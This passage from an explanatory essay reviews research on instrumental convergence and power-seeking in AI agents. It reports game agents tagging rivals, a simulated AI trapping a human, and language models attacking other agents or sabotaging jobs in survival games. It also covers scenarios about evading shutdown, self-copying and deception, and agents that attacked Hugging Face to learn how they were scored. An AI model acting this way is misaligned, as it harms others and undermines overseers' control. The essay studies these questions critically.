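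This is a strong objection to using the theorem to predict how real systems will behave. Thorstad's argument that training will instil better values is weaker. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, if told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model would do in the middle of a long task when nobody had pointed out the harm.

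### How much convergence predicts

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, finds more truth in the thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines an agent that maximises expected utility but whose final goals are unknown, and models this by drawing its goals at random. On this account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one choice leaves open everything another does and something more, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If the choice widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it.

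But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then always predict which choice a random agent is more likely to make. We also need to know something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two powers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth will prefer the first power, which guarantees it an outcome it likes, while the second would give it only a five-in-six chance. An agent that likes just one outcome will prefer the second, because a half is better than a third.

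Tagging is also a tradeoff, since the attacker gives up apples now for a better chance at apples later. We could predict it in Gathering only because we knew the agents' goal and roughly how many apples they would give up by tagging. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which is attractive for almost any goal, and less predictive in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent may want.

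Mathematics can show what follows from an agent's preferences, but not which preferences a trained system will have. For example, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under certain conditions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown if it prefers its prospects when left on, and will reliably cause its shutdown if it prefers its prospects when switched off.

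Tarsney also leaves open when an agent that seeks power for itself will try to take it from others. If friends ordering a pizza will all go along with whatever anyone suggests, each has complete power over the toppings and no reason to disempower the rest. Tarsney suggests that power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not defer to one another. Scarcity also matters in Gathering, where two agents that each want apples for themselves are rivals when 0.2 apples appear per step but lose nothing by each other's presence when 1.0 appear per step.

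## Later experiments with other rewards, other goals and language models

Two agents in Gathering are rivals because each earns points only for its own apples. If the critics were right that the agents merely followed their incentives, changing the incentives should change their behaviour. Leibo and colleagues did not try this in Gathering, where an apple was always worth one point to the agent that collected it. Later researchers changed the rewards or the goals, and some used language models that had not been trained to play the game.

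### A shared score

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Víctor Gallego put ten players in Gathering and judged them on their average reward. A language model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a program to play the game, and all ten players ran it. The model then rewrote the program three times, each time after receiving the previous version's score.

Rewarding players for their average score removes the reason to attack. In the earlier calculation, with 0.2 apples appearing per step, an attack raises the attacker's total over 30 steps from 3 apples to 5. It lowers the rival's total from 3 to 1, assuming the rival takes every apple that appears while the attacker is aiming, so the average stays at 3. With 1.0 apples per step, the attack leaves both players with fewer apples, and the average falls from 15 to 7.5.

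In some runs, Gallego showed the model only the average reward. In others, the model also saw four social measures: the players' total harvest, how equally they shared it, how late in the game they were still finding apples, and how many players were active. In both cases, Gallego told the model to maximise the average reward. The table gives efficiency, the number of apples the ten players together collected per step.

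| Program | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reward and social measures | 4.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reward only | 4.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reward and social measures | 3.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reward only | 3.47 |
| Simple collector | 1.29 |
| Q-learner | 0.77 |

Gallego inspected the code and found that the programs written with social measures divided the map into territories, assigning each area to the player who could reach it soonest, and did not attack. Avoiding attacks does not alone explain their high scores, because the simple collector, which sends each player to the nearest apple, also never fires and scored less than a third as much as Gemini's programs.

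So a shared score produced good programs that did not use the beam, as the critics would expect. The programs written with reward-only feedback fit their account less well, because they included elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. The reward did not favour fighting. The model may have written those routines because the game has a beam and Gallego supplied code for aiming it, though the experiment did not test this. The language model had three rewrites in which to drop behaviour that did not increase its reward, compared with 40 million steps for DeepMind's agents.

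### Unrelated goals

Every agent in Gathering is rewarded for collecting apples, so the game cannot show whether agents with different goals would also get in each other's way. Harris and Suo (2022) simulated this case in *Instrumental convergence*. They put two agents in a maze of 31 squares. For every pair of positions the agents could occupy, each agent had a random reward between 0 and 1, unrelated to the other's.

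One agent stood for a human and learned the best policy for its goal as if it were alone. The other stood for a powerful AI and learned the best response to that policy, which stayed fixed. Harris and Suo repeated this for many pairs of goals and worked out how useful each situation *s* was to each agent on average. They called this quantity POWER:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s) - R(s)\right]$$

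Here *V*(*s*) is the discounted reward from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward at *s*, and the average is over the random goals. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step, so an agent that could expect a reward of 0.7 at every later step would have a POWER of 0.7.

Harris and Suo then compared the two agents' POWER across all the situations. A negative correlation means that situations useful to one agent tended to be bad for the other.

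| Discount factor | Agents may share a square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the goals were unrelated. Blocking made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents, since both had fewer options when side by side and benefited from keeping apart. It made the conflict worse for far-sighted agents, because the AI's most useful positions were then those from which it could soon trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo noticed that this option became valuable quite abruptly, at a discount factor somewhere above 0.9.

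Trapping the human resembles tagging because both take time now and improve the agent's prospects later. The simulation also includes a range of goals, which Gathering lacks. Its results support the weakest of Thorstad's claims, that some means are useful for many goals, at least in this maze. The critics' description remains true, since the agents were still only following their rewards. But it is less reassuring here, because a designer could not have prevented the conflict just by replacing apples with another randomly chosen goal.

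However, the set-up builds in some of the conflict. Each reward depends on where both agents are, so whenever the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards, even if the two can walk through each other. An agent that cared only about its own square would not have this problem. The human also cannot adapt to the AI, which makes the human easy to exploit. Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, far short of a systematic study.

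### No training in the game

Language models can play a game from a written description, without any rewards. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight of them in a grid world where agents use up energy and die when it runs out. The prompt gave no goal, only the rules, which included that agents could share energy and could "attack and kill" others to take theirs.

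In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Standing still used 1 unit per step and moving used 2. In a second version, Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence to tell the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked, original prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
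| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and three smaller models | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are imprecise because they appear to come from only six trials per condition. Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, and the standard deviations they report for sharing also fit six trials. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials under the original prompt and one of six under the other. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Six trials without an attack are also weak evidence that a model is peaceful, since its true attack rate could still be as high as about 39%. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

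Even so, the simplest form of the critics' objection, that the game's rewards taught the agent to attack, can't explain GPT-4o's attacks, because the model had never earned a reward in this world. Its earlier training must have shaped what it did, but that explains very little, because training shapes everything a model does.

These attacks are also harder to call instrumental than tagging was, because the prompt set no goal for them to serve. Stolen energy would have kept an agent going for up to 20 more steps, and as far as the agent knew, it might have found food in that time. But the experiment was supposed to find out whether the agent was aiming at survival, so we can't assume it was.

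Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, explicitly told each of five small open models to maximise either its own energy or the group's. The models earned energy by answering exam questions and spent it on every word they generated. In the main comparison, models with the selfish goal never gave energy away. With the group goal, 29% of one model's actions were donations, and the group's donations went almost entirely to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy.

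In a further test, an agent could spend 10 units to make one of the day's 12 jobs worthless to everyone. One model did this four times across all the runs, and only when it had the selfish goal. One would expect sabotage to be this rare among agents that follow incentives, because it gained them almost nothing. Ruining a job left no extra energy for the saboteur, whereas tagging a rival in Gathering leaves more apples for the shooter. Hansen and colleagues also tested scarcity by halving the number of jobs, but they did not combine it with sabotage. Their results therefore do not show what these models would do when harming a rival benefits them.

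It is also unclear whether scarcity makes language models more aggressive. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, ran survival games with 16 agents, all using the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and varied how much food they needed each turn. The agents attacked 76 and 85 times in the two games with the lowest food requirement, but only 19 times in the game with the highest. This was mainly because the agents that needed the most food died sooner, which ended their game after 20 turns instead of 60. As a share of all actions, attacks fell only from about 12% to about 9%.

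Pasichnyk ran just one game at most settings, so small differences mean little. But the totals show that a Claude model could attack often in one survival game, even though Masumori and Ikegami saw no attacks from two other Claude models in theirs. Conclusions about which models are peaceful in one game may not hold in another.

### "Survival instinct"

Masumori and Ikegami concluded that their agents had "survival instincts", and they used this psychological term in their paper's title. In 2017, by contrast, the claims that DeepMind's agents had feelings such as stress and fear came mostly from newspapers.

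GPT-4o attacked less when the "game" prompt told it that it was playing a game, which the researchers took as a sign that its attacks under the original prompt reflected a genuine instinct. But the change could be explained equally well by the way a language model continues a text to suit what came before, since a fight to the death suits a story about starvation better than it suits a friendly game. It would also be odd if one sentence could nearly switch off a genuine instinct. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking under the "game" prompt too, although the paper's text reverses this result.

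In their other main test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned them that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. Four models obeyed in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had attacked its neighbour in half of the earlier trials, so a single drive to stay alive does not explain its behaviour well. GPT-4o-mini went for the treasure only half the time even when the path was safe, which suggests that some of its failures had nothing to do with danger.

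The behaviour of Hansen and colleagues' agents is also hard to reconcile with a universal instinct. The researchers prompted the agents to stay active, but the model that donated most ran out of energy in two of its five runs with the group goal and in none with the selfish goal.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, had warned against this kind of reading a month before Masumori and Ikegami's paper. They compared research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. Excited researchers took impressive anecdotes as evidence of language, until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues asked AI researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper controls and avoid unwarranted mental terms.

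Masumori and Ikegami's work partly meets those standards. They print a message in which an attacker tells its victim "No hard feelings", which is memorable but weak evidence of why the model attacked. The safe path, however, was a sensible control. They also replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording and saw similar behaviour, so the word "kill" was probably not responsible.

They suggest that language models learned ways of surviving from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. This is plausible, and it is a real difference from DeepMind's agents, which were not trained on text. But it explains the behaviour as learned patterns and doesn't need the word "instinct".

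### Stages of training

The language models in these experiments had all finished training, so the results cannot show which part of it made attacks more or less likely. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) investigated this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by testing saved copies of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive points in its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

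Each copy responded to the same 76 written scenarios, which covered behaviours such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the relevant behaviour. The instrumental rate is the share of responses that scored at least 0.5.

| Point in training | Instrumental rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
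| After imitation | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Most of the rise from 25.0% to 46.1% came before reinforcement learning began. The peak may be partly noise, since the rate was much lower 25 steps earlier and the intervals overlap widely. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses at step 200, which is poor for a yes-or-no question. The later decline is more convincing, because the two judges agreed on 88% of the final model's responses and a larger model from the same family also had a lower rate at the end of reinforcement learning (22.4%) than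 after imitation (35.5%).

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics and code give a model little direct reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. If that explains the decline, it supports the critics, because whether reinforcement learning encourages such behaviour would then depend on what it rewards. But no one has yet tested this directly by comparing different rewards on the same model.

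The limit on response length could also explain the decline. The researchers capped each response at 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), and models of this kind often reason at length before answering. If the later copies wrote longer reasoning, the cap may have cut off more of their responses before they reached a plan that a judge could mark as instrumental. Alparslan and colleagues do not list this among their study's limitations.

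The measure also covers only what a model writes, whereas DeepMind's agents actually fired the beam. In one scenario, the model is asked how it would deal with climate sceptics at a conference and invited to include steps that "humans may not immediately notice". A devious answer shows only that the model will write such a plan when prompted.

Behaviour that follows an incentive can still do harm outside a game. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, their main motive seemed to be learning how their work was scored.
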